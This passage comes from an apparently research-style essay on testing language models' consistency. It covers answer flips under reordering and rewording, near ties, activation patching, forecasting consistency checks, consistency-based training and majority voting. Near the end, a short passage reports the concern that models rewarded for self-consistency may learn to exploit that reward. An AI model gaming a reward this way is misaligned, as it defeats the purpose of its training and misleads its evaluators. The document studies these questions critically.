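How many questions flip depends on how many margins fall in that band. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1.5, the flip rate is

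Φ((0.5 − μ)/1.5) − Φ((−0.5 − μ)/1.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table shows the results for four sets of questions, from easy to very hard. The bias is the same in every row.

| Average margin | Accuracy, bias helps | Accuracy, bias hurts | Questions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 84% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
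| −2 | 16% | 5% | 11% |

The flip rate more than doubles from the second row to the third, although the bias has not changed. A tester comparing a model's results on an easy exam and a hard one could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model was more biased on the hard one. On very hard questions the flip rate falls again, because the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

The flip rate alone also does not show whether a model has a strong bias or makes many close decisions. Doubling the bias to 1.0 on the questions with an average margin of 2 would flip 23% of them, nearly as many as flip with the original bias of 0.5 when the average margin is 0.5.

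Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) studied GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They suggested that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and a preference for certain positions then decides between them. On more than 60% of the questions where order affected GPT-4's answer, it also affected InstructGPT's. In one of these questions, the models had to say what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". Ties like this come partly from the question, so reordering its options can change the answers of different models.

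*Consider, Then Choose* tested this more directly by measuring certainty separately from order. The researchers had Qwen3 8B judge each option without seeing the others, then grouped the questions by the probability of the leading option. They also shuffled the full list of 20 options and counted how often the model's ordinary answer changed.

| Probability of the leading option, judged alone | Answers that changed |
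|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or higher | 7% |

The pattern fits the near-tie explanation, but the last row suggests the explanation is incomplete. Either something else causes flips on questions where the model's confidence seems high, or judging options one at a time overstates that confidence.

The model's confidence when it saw the whole list was a much poorer guide. It averaged between 93% and 99.5% in every group, so it would have revealed hardly any close decisions to a tester. Confidence in a single reply can be more useful in other models. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) measured how widely medical image models spread their probability over the possible answers. When a question whose answer flipped under rewording was compared with one whose answer did not, the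 flipped one had the wider spread about 82% of the time. Keeping only the 80% of questions with the narrowest spread lowered the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%.

Changes to the question itself can push a model towards a tie between two answers before its answer changes. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents from a French arithmetic question. With a few accents missing, Qwen3 14B still gave the right answer, but the probability of that answer had already changed. With one more word altered, the model switched to a wrong answer. A tester who counted only changed answers would have missed the effect of the lighter edit.

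To control for near ties, a tester can group questions by content margin and compare flip rates within each group. If two models flip equally often at the same margins, the difference in their overall rates comes from how many of their decisions are close. The tester should measure the margin separately, for example by scoring each option alone. If the margin is calculated from the replies that show the flips, flipped questions will tend to have small margins simply because averaging two different choices brings the options closer together.

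### Mistakes in the reasoning

If a flip survives all these checks, the tester can look for where the solution went wrong. When a model writes out its steps, the tester can start by reading them. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) sorted errors by hand into five types, such as missing steps and wrong final steps. The most common type was a wrong interpretation at the start, for example of a percentage or the word "double". Other errors were in arithmetic, such as adding 175, 140 and 280 to get 695 instead of 595. Some solutions marked wrong followed from a different but consistent reading of an ambiguous problem, so reading the steps can also expose a faulty version of the problem.

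But a wrong step does not always explain a wrong answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered the steps of worked solutions and found that recent models mostly still got the right answer. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98% of the time whether or not some steps were missing, and that Gemini 3 Flash could recover from an arithmetic error in the steps. To show that a particular step matters, the tester has to correct it and see whether the final answer changes. For calculations, the tester can also check whether arithmetic with larger numbers is the cause by having the model write a program, as Długosz and colleagues did.

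Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for causes inside the models. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K problems. They renamed the characters in 341 pairs and changed the number format in the other 336, such as writing "5 dollars" for "$5" or "60 percent" for "60%". They tested three small, now old models with greedy decoding. The last two columns show how many failures they could reverse.

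| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs | Fixed by copying internal states | Fixed by the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

These flip rates count only problems that a model got right in the original version and wrong in the new one. The true share of changed answers is therefore at least this high, but the rates do not measure how far accuracy fell.

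Every flip of this kind is an error on the new version, so accuracy on the new versions was at most 71.2% for Qwen (100 − 28.8) and 66.5% for Llama. Faghih and colleagues measured the same two models on GSM8K with the original wording and got 91.0% and 77.8%. If the models did equally well on Han and colleagues' originals, then swapping names and number formats lowered Qwen's accuracy by at least 19.8 points and Llama's by at least 11.3. Yet in Faghih and colleagues' study, full paraphrases lowered each model's accuracy by only about 6 points.

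Surprisingly, such small edits did more damage than rewriting the whole question. Differences in the prompts and the selection of problems may explain part of the gap, and so may the scoring program. Han and colleagues told the models to put the final answer after a special marker, and a problem containing "5 dollars" could lead a model to write its answer in a form the program doesn't recognize. Han and colleagues report neither the accuracy on the originals nor a check of the scoring, so their flip rates are weak evidence of faulty reasoning.

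The researchers looked inside the models in three ways. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. The researchers first worked out which token the model would predict if it stopped at each layer, and compared these predictions for the original problem and the new version. The predictions began to differ at an earlier layer in problems that flipped. In Mistral, for example, they first differed at layer 9.1 on average, compared with 11.6 in problems that did not flip.

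They also counted how often the difference grew from one layer to the next. When a flipped problem was compared with a stable one, the flipped problem had the higher count 68% of the time in Mistral, 59% in Llama and 56% in Qwen, against 50% by chance. On multiple-choice questions in Ok and colleagues' study, the gap between the two leading options was better at telling flipped questions from stable ones, at about 85%. The models and tasks differed, but near ties between answers look like the stronger explanation so far.

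The second part, activation patching, tests for causes. The researchers ran the model on the new version of a problem but replaced some of the internal states in one layer with those from its run on the original, which it had solved. If this restored the right answer, the failure depended on something in that layer. Patching restored the right answer for 43 of 60 failures in Llama but for almost none in the other two models. Han and colleagues therefore describe Llama's failures as localised and the others' as spread over many layers.

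In the third part, Han and colleagues switched off one component of one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in many cases, even in the models where patching had failed. In Qwen, for instance, it worked for 29 of 60 failures with one type of component and 24 with the other. But a failure counted as fixed if the right answer returned for any one of the 28 layers. When two answers are nearly tied, many kinds of disturbance could restore the right one by chance. In their study of distracting clauses, Qu and Gomes checked for this by also changing randomly chosen components. Han and colleagues report no such comparison, so their result does not show that the components they switched off had caused the failures.

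Finally, they tried to repair the models. Steering worked best for Llama, fixing 12.2% of its failures. It adds a fixed correction to the model's internal states, calculated from the average difference between the original and new versions. Retraining three of Llama's layers fixed 11.3%. No method fixed more than 7.2% of failures in Qwen or 5.2% in Mistral, and directly editing Qwen's weights made the problem slightly worse.

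Han and colleagues take these results as confirming their prediction that localised failures would be the easiest to repair. But only one of their models had localised failures, and it had a one-in-three chance of ranking first by chance alone. Even in that model, about 88% of the failures remained. Patching did much better, but it needs internal states from a version of the problem that the model has already solved, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a repair.

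Several causes can act together. For example, a label bias can determine the answer when two options are nearly tied. The table lists the causes in the order a tester should check them.

| Cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring error | Unreadable replies are more common in one version | Score the same replies by a second rule, and read a sample without knowing the right answers |
| Run-to-run variation | Answers change as often on a plain repeat | Run every version several times |
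| Changed meaning or difficulty | Careful people also change their answers, or the numbers are larger | Solve the new version from scratch, and match the number ranges |
| Label bias | The preference follows a label to new positions | Change the labels but keep the order, or divide out the label prior |
| Position bias | The preference stays with one position under any labels | Put the right answer in every position equally often |
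| Near tie | Answers switch between the two leading options, mostly at small content margins | Score each option alone, and compare flip rates at equal margins |
| Mistake in the reasoning | The written solution goes wrong at the same step in repeated runs | Correct that step and see whether the right answer returns |

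## Whether consistent models are more often right

Many researchers would like to use consistency to choose between models, or even as a goal in training, as well as to reveal errors. Both of these further uses assume that more consistent models are more often right. A very accurate model can't flip often, because each flip means that at least one of its answers is wrong. But a model that rarely flips may still be wrong most of the time, so researchers have to measure how well consistency predicts accuracy.

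### Errors found without an answer key

Consistency checks are most useful when nobody can verify the answers. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now very old, on 380 forecasting questions about events years ahead. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. If a quantity can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, forecasts of it should move only that way too. Conditional forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share of scores above 0.2.

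| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same forecast after rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Moves only in the possible direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Only the rewording rule tests a change that keeps the question's meaning the same. The other rules compare different questions whose answers constrain one another. The researchers also repeated identical questions, and from this test they attributed less than 20% of the large violations to randomness.

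They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail in 1,560 cases based on real criminal records. In 78 of them, it denied bail but then granted it when the researchers made the defendant's record worse. In a position from a master-level chess game, the engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, and the check had exposed a real blunder, because the move gave White a chance to force checkmate.

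Consistency checks reveal particular errors, but they may not show which system is better overall. After testing a second superhuman chess engine, Stockfish, Fluri and colleagues concluded that consistency does not necessarily correlate with the usual measures of performance.

### How well consistency predicted forecasting accuracy

Testing whether consistency predicts accuracy requires questions with known answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. All the questions were resolved after the models' training data ended, so the researchers knew the outcomes but the models had not seen them in training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event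 happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

They measured inconsistency as the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives two candidates a 60% chance each and only one can win, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

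−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite score zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. The 89% and 1% pair scores worse because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome, while the second forecast for that outcome is 1%.

The table shows how strongly this measure correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

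| Measure | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency under rewording predicted forecasting accuracy about as well as an ordinary exam did on one set of questions, and less well on the other. The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy much better on both sets. These correlations are imprecise because the forecasters came from only eight language models and the researchers left out any forecaster that scored worse than always answering 50%.

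A forecaster that always answers 50% helps explain why some checks predict accuracy much better than others. It gives the same forecast after any rewording, and its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 1. It passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything about the world. It fails the conditional check because its forecasts for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, while its forecast for A and B together is 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails were among the four that best predicted accuracy.

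Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them consistent. Their program collected the model's forecasts for an event and its opposite, for example, and adjusted them to add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% would become about 45% and 55%. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program enforced, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. This is not very surprising, since the adjustment only combines forecasts the model has already made.

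Prompting had a similarly narrow effect. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations of the rewording rule and of Bayes' rule each rose by five cases, which could be chance.

### Judging philosophical arguments

Many philosophical questions may never have agreed answers, unlike forecasting questions, which are eventually resolved. But people can often agree on whether two questions are equivalent, so Oesterheld asked whether consistency could measure philosophical competence, and perhaps later serve as a training target.

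The experiment used a collection described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It contains 951 critiques of short arguments, mostly on philosophy, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. One argument is meant to derive a moral duty from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated it close to 0, because the premise only reports a belief. They gave a rating close to 1 to a critique that identified the hidden moral claim in the second premise. A model's error in this test is roughly the share of pairs of critiques that it ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the experts rated very differently.

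Oesterheld had models reword critiques slightly and approved 398 of the new versions by hand. Each judge model rated each wording 20 to 40 times, enough to compute an unbiased estimate of the squared difference between two wordings' average ratings.

| Judges compared | Correlation between inconsistency and error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, without one outlier | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The same, with the outlier restored | 0.19 | 0.30 |
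| GPT-5 Nano with 116 random prompts and temperatures | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with 105 random prompts and temperatures | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The outlier was a Qwen3 model about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it halves the ordinary correlation but barely changes the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models (0.35 with it, 0.36 without). So the link between inconsistency and error probably does not depend on excluding it, but the link is weak. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the variation in error, and with 32 models the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

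The comparisons between prompts are closer to practical use, because developers can easily change a prompt. Across prompts, consistency and accuracy were weakly correlated in GPT-5 Nano (0.24) and almost uncorrelated in Haiku 3, but this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The measurements for individual prompts were so noisy that nearly all their confidence intervals overlapped. Such noise weakens a correlation, so the true correlation in GPT-5 Nano may be stronger than the measured one. Oesterheld called the experiment small and preliminary, and planned a full paper.

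A judge that gives every critique a score of 0.5 would look perfectly consistent. Some of the random prompts contained only examples with very low ratings, which could similarly lead a model to give everything a low score. Oesterheld therefore divided the squared difference between the scores of equivalent critiques by the variance of the judge's scores over the whole dataset.

Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and differ by 0.06 between two wordings. Its normalised inconsistency is 0.06²/0.3² = 0.04. If a second judge compresses the same scores into a tenth of the range, both numbers are ten times smaller and the result is still 0.04. Without dividing by the variance, the second judge would look 100 times as consistent. A judge that always gives the same score gets 0/0, which is undefined, so it no longer counts as perfectly consistent.

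Oesterheld points out that the normalisation lets a judge improve its result by giving more extreme scores. For example, if a judge gave 1 to every long critique and 0 to every short one, its scores would vary widely across the dataset but hardly ever change after a light rewording. It might also rank the critiques fairly well. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak. A judge could therefore be consistent and accurate on this dataset without following any of the arguments.

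### "Consistency without correctness"

The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues that defined true reasoning as invariance also tried to train models to be invariant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K problems paired with Python programs that solve them. They tested the models on 1,121 original problems and 6,701 versions of those problems with new numbers, about six per problem. The models answered by writing programs, so the computer did the arithmetic.

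A "new error" in the table is a problem that a model solved in its original form but failed in at least one altered version. The results are for training on problems with variables in place of names and numbers. Training on the ordinary text gave almost the same results.

| Result on GSM8K | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original problems | 83.6% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
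| Accuracy, new numbers | 69.2% | 74.6% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Gap, in points | 14.4 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| New errors | 431 | 212 | 416 | 272 |
| Wrong in every version, including the original | 20 | 48 | 158 | 204 |

Llama and Mistral both became more consistent and more often right. New errors fell sharply, and accuracy on the altered problems rose by 5.4 points for Llama and about 4 for Mistral. Zhou and colleagues describe the outcome as "consistency without correctness" because the gap between accuracy on the original and altered problems hardly changed despite the fall in new errors, but the gap held steady because accuracy on the originals rose too.

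The comparison also mixes two scoring methods. Some problems need a whole number, such as the minimum number of boxes, but a program may return a fraction. The accuracies in the table count such answers as wrong, while the new errors are those that remain after automatic rounding. With rounding, Llama's accuracy on the altered problems rose from 76.0% to 83.1%, and the gap from its unrounded score on the originals shrank from 7.6 to 5.2 points. Without rounding, its new errors fell from 569 to 348, a drop of 39% instead of half.

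The last row supports a narrower version of the claim. After training, the number of problems failed in every version rose by 28 for Llama and 46 for Mistral. Training seems to have made the models consistent on problems they had solved only some of the time, mostly by making them consistently right but sometimes by making them consistently wrong.

The improvement did not carry over to other tasks. On MATH problems with new numbers, Llama's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.9%, and its new errors barely changed. When it solved GSM8K problems in words instead of code, its new errors fell only from 611 to 584.

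Faulty answer keys make the gaps hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that about 8% of the keys for the altered GSM8K problems and 17% of those for MATH were wrong. A solver that made no mistakes would therefore score about 92% and 83%, and would seem to have trouble with new numbers. A single faulty key can also cause a solved problem to be counted as a new error. The researchers say that removing the faulty items changed the gaps only modestly. That is surprising for GSM8K, because the eight points that faulty keys could account for are more than half of Llama's gap.

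Models can make consistent mistakes without any special training. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein report that GPT-4o repeated its mistakes whatever the phrasing or language of the prompt, but that its answers often became inconsistent when very different prompts relied on the same information. Two distantly related questions may therefore expose an error that rewording a single question would not. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) found that agreement among several answers to one question was the best of the existing reliability signals it compared, but that it also missed systematic reasoning errors.

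### Training on many versions

Training can improve consistency and accuracy together when every version of a problem comes with the right answer. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems in which some values are calculated from others. The ordinary training set listed the facts in the order needed to solve each problem. They made extra versions by shuffling the facts and adding irrelevant ones. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B over four levels of difficulty.

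| Method | Facts in solving order | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Extra worked solutions, same questions | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra versions of the questions | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Ordinary training, then a vote over eight paraphrases | 64.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

Extra worked solutions made little difference, so the large gains came from varying the questions. The voting method in the last row was also very consistent, but it lost 13 points in the order that the model already handled well. Varied training also lowered the accuracy of a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model from 23.0% to 11.5% on the hardest problems with the facts in solving order.

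Yao and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer in every order, and its answers became consistent as a result. This experiment therefore does not show that consistency itself made the model more accurate.

Other methods reward agreement alone. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers a question several times and earns more reward the more its final answers agree, even if nobody knows the right answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would earn the full reward. The method can improve accuracy only if the answer the model converges on is usually right.

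Results so far are mixed. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) reports substantial gains on questions about images from rewarding models for answering logically equivalent questions consistently. The reward did not require a strict match to the right answer. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models fine-tuned on examples of consistent judgement generalised poorly to new scenarios, so the researchers switched to a consistency reward.

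Any such reward encourages shortcuts. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent, but accepts that they may learn to exploit the reward if it depends on human feedback, especially when people judge consistency from plausible explanations. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for checks that the model is likely to fail, which would soon catch a forecaster that always answers 50%.

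### Voting across versions

Taking a model's most common answer across several versions of a question can also improve accuracy, without any training. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) tried this with 12 open models in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They changed the order of the solved examples in the prompt, had each model reword the question, and translated the problems into other languages. The table shows some of their results on 500 problems from MATH.

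| Model | One ordinary prompt | Vote over rewordings (5 answers) | Vote over all three changes (19 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.6% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.2% | 67.0% | 78.8% |

Across all 12 models, voting over rewordings raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points on these problems and 2.9 points on GSM8K. Voting over all three changes raised it by 10 points on the MATH problems.

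Part of this gain comes from voting itself, which also works when the model answers the same prompt several times with random sampling. Lai and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K with equal numbers of answers. Voting across languages did slightly worse than resampling the English prompt for Llama 3.1, but better for Qwen2.5 with at least 16 answers. The models generally needed 8 to 16 answers to beat a single greedy answer, so the method takes much more computation.

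A vote makes answers more consistent whether or not they are right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability p on each version independently. The majority of three versions is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Suppose a model answers a two-option question three times independently, and the majority answer is taken. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting raises the chance that two separate results agree in both cases, from 58% to 66% in the first and from 52% to 54% in the second. On questions where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer, voting therefore makes it more consistent and less accurate.

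How well voting works also depends on the quality of the versions. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, majority voting was less accurate than the original wording in 22 of 26 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, but on GSM8K it was more accurate than the average across wordings for all 13 models. The models found the paraphrases harder than the originals, and voting recovered most of the lost accuracy. In Lai and colleagues' test, the vote included the original question and prompts that let the model reword a question before solving it. Those prompts often gave higher accuracy than the ordinary one even without a vote.

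### Separating consistency from general ability

More capable models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which could explain all the correlations between models described above. A commenter on Oesterheld's post whose colleagues study similar questions reports that consistency rises clearly with capability and expects this to confound many of the results.

A moderate link between inconsistency and general ability would be enough to produce the correlation of 0.38 that Oesterheld measured between inconsistency and error. If ability has a correlation of −0.5 with inconsistency and −0.8 with error, and inconsistency and error are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them will be (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.40. These two inputs are invented, but the scores on this dataset do closely follow general ability.

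A tester can measure general ability separately, for example with several unrelated exams, and check whether consistency helps predict errors beyond what those scores predict. The consistency and accuracy tests should use different questions, because flips and errors on the same questions are linked arithmetically and would correlate for that reason alone. Paleka and colleagues' comparison with MMLU is a start, but it treats the two predictors separately and so does not show what consistency adds to MMLU.

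Models with equal accuracy can differ in consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 logic questions, each with a family of reformulations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4 mini on only 60.3%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's figure to 85.4%. The consistency score therefore captures a difference that accuracy on the original questions misses, but these results don't show whether it predicts errors on other tasks.

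If consistency predicts accuracy for any reason, it can help someone choose between models, but training on consistency requires that it cause accuracy. Oesterheld changed the prompt while keeping the model fixed, which rules out differences between models as the explanation for the link. But a prompt that makes a model think more carefully may improve both consistency and accuracy, so this does not isolate the effect of consistency.

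A training experiment could test whether making a model more consistent also makes it more accurate. Researchers would start with identical copies of one model and train one group to give the same answer to different versions of a question, without showing it the right answers. A control group would get the same questions and the same amount of training, but with rewards unrelated to agreement. The researchers would then compare the groups' accuracy on new subjects and their consistency under kinds of change that neither group had seen. They would also check that the first group had not learned to give the same answer to every question. If that group became more accurate than the control group, training for consistency would have caused the gain. If it became only more consistent, the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models would more likely reflect general ability.

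## When an accuracy swing is a reason for distrust

If a tester has checked the scoring and measured the noise floor and still finds a large accuracy swing, the model's answers depend on something that should be irrelevant. That alone doesn't settle whether to trust the model, because people's answers also depend on irrelevant things, and a flaw that makes a model unreliable for one use may never appear in another.

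### People do worse on some versions too

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have disguised it in stories that keep its structure, so a solution to one version translates into a solution to any other. In one story, monsters pass globes to each other, and in another, they change the sizes of the globes they hold. People took about twice as long to solve the second. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the original puzzle.

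The main explanation is that some versions make the solver keep more in mind while planning a move. In a later experiment, when people worked on a computer screen instead of with pencil and paper, the gap between easy and hard versions was much smaller, perhaps because the screen showed some of what they would otherwise have had to remember. Notation can have a similar effect. Multiplying 73 by 27 is easier than multiplying LXXIII by XXVII, although the numbers are the same.

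These experiments measured time, but a model that has to reply at once cannot take 16 times as long on a harder version, so the added difficulty is more likely to produce a wrong answer. Models that reason before answering can take longer, as QwQ-32B did on disguised Blocksworld puzzles.

Exams give more direct evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite several studies in which people's multiple-choice scores changed when the answer options were reordered. Students may also take hints from how the options look. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, the average score was 66% on questions whose longest option was the right one and 62% on questions without this flaw. This evidence is weaker because the two groups contained different questions, which may have differed in difficulty.

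People who can reason also fail consistency tests. Gupta and colleagues reply that human scores fluctuate because of mental and physical factors unrelated to the test. They argue that because models have no such biological limits, models should vary less than people, or not at all.

This reply works for tiredness and wandering attention, but less well for the Tower of Hanoi, where a version's difficulty comes from how much the solver has to keep track of. A model also does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. And whether a model has an excuse matters little to someone who acts on a wrong answer. For that person, the useful comparison is between the model's error rate and that of whoever would otherwise do the work, on the same versions.

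### Having an ability and showing it

A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction to fit machines too. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

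Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, questioning whether a good result reflects a real ability but taking a bad result as proof that the ability is missing. They describe three things that can hide an ability, and the last column of the table applies these to consistency tests.

| What gets in the way | Example in a language model | Possible case in a consistency test |
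|---|---|---|
| Extra demands of the task | It often does worse when asked which sentence is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences | It has to connect its answer with an emoji label |
| Too little computation | It fails when it answers at once but succeeds after writing out steps | It has to reply with a single letter |
| Interference | It has learned a general method for a kind of addition, but memorised answers still get in the way | A familiar name brings up a memorised answer |

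Comparisons with people can also be unfair. In one study of nested sentences, people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard in which researchers ignore people's slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model.

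In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to the argument from irrelevant changes, which they call the robustness strategy. They compare it to the case of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers. Similarly, if a model fails on a task that an ability should cover, that ability becomes a worse explanation of the model's earlier successes.

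The argument lowers confidence in the ability, and how far depends on what else could explain the failure. Suppose a tester is 70% sure that a model has an ability, and the model then fails a reordering test. If models with the ability fail such a test 20% of the time and models without it fail 60% of the time, the tester's confidence should fall to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 44%.

If the format is so awkward that even able models fail half the time, it should fall only to 66%.

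Grzankowski and colleagues add that human errors can be systematic without ruling out an ability. People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists infer from this that people use a shortcut in some situations, not that they can't judge combined probabilities. Grzankowski and colleagues do accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability.

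*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that human mistakes don't excuse those of models. People make mistakes through limited memory or lapses of attention, but models "fail for very different reasons", namely that they learn surface patterns and miss the structure of the problem. Fodor's best evidence concerns BERT, an early language model. It was nearly perfect on logic problems generated in the same way as its training problems, but its accuracy dropped on problems generated in another way, nearly to chance on the harder ones. Both methods drew on the same range of problems, so a memory limit would not explain the drop.

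Fodor also cites accuracy swings of up to 25 points when answer options change order. These are weaker evidence for the argument, because a swing shows that order mattered but not why. The evidence is also old. Fodor doubted that reasoning models would avoid the problem, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved nearly as many planning problems when the names were random strings as when they were ordinary words.

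*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes a different objection. People struggle with deeply nested sentences because their working memory is limited, so we can say that their performance falls short of their competence. The paper argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. That may be true of a model that processes a sentence in one pass, but on many reasoning tasks extra computation turns wrong answers into right ones. More reasoning also made GPT-5.4 mini much more consistent on families of logic questions.

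An appeal to hidden competence can therefore be tested, because a failure caused by the answer format should disappear in another format. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests judging competence by the probabilities a model gives to whole pieces of text, and performance by its responses to prompts. By that standard, a model that gives "Omar" the highest probability as the answer to the height question has the competence, even if it picks Lena when she is option A.

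But a user receives the answer the model gives to their prompt, so trust in a particular use depends on how well the model performs in that use. Knowing whether the model has the underlying competence helps in predicting how it will do elsewhere and in deciding whether a better format could fix the problem.

### Four questions about the use

| Question | More reason for distrust | Less reason for distrust |
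|---|---|---|
| Does the change occur in use? | Real requests vary in this way | Only testers make this change |
| Is the error random or directed? | It favours one side, and someone can choose the version | It falls on all sides equally |
| Does average or worst-case behaviour matter? | A single wrong answer does serious harm | Errors are cheap, or average out |
| Do flips fall on uncertain answers? | The model flips on answers it gives with high confidence | The model marks most of these answers as uncertain |

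On the first question, the total variation is what counts, including the noise floor, because a user gets a wrong answer whatever caused it.

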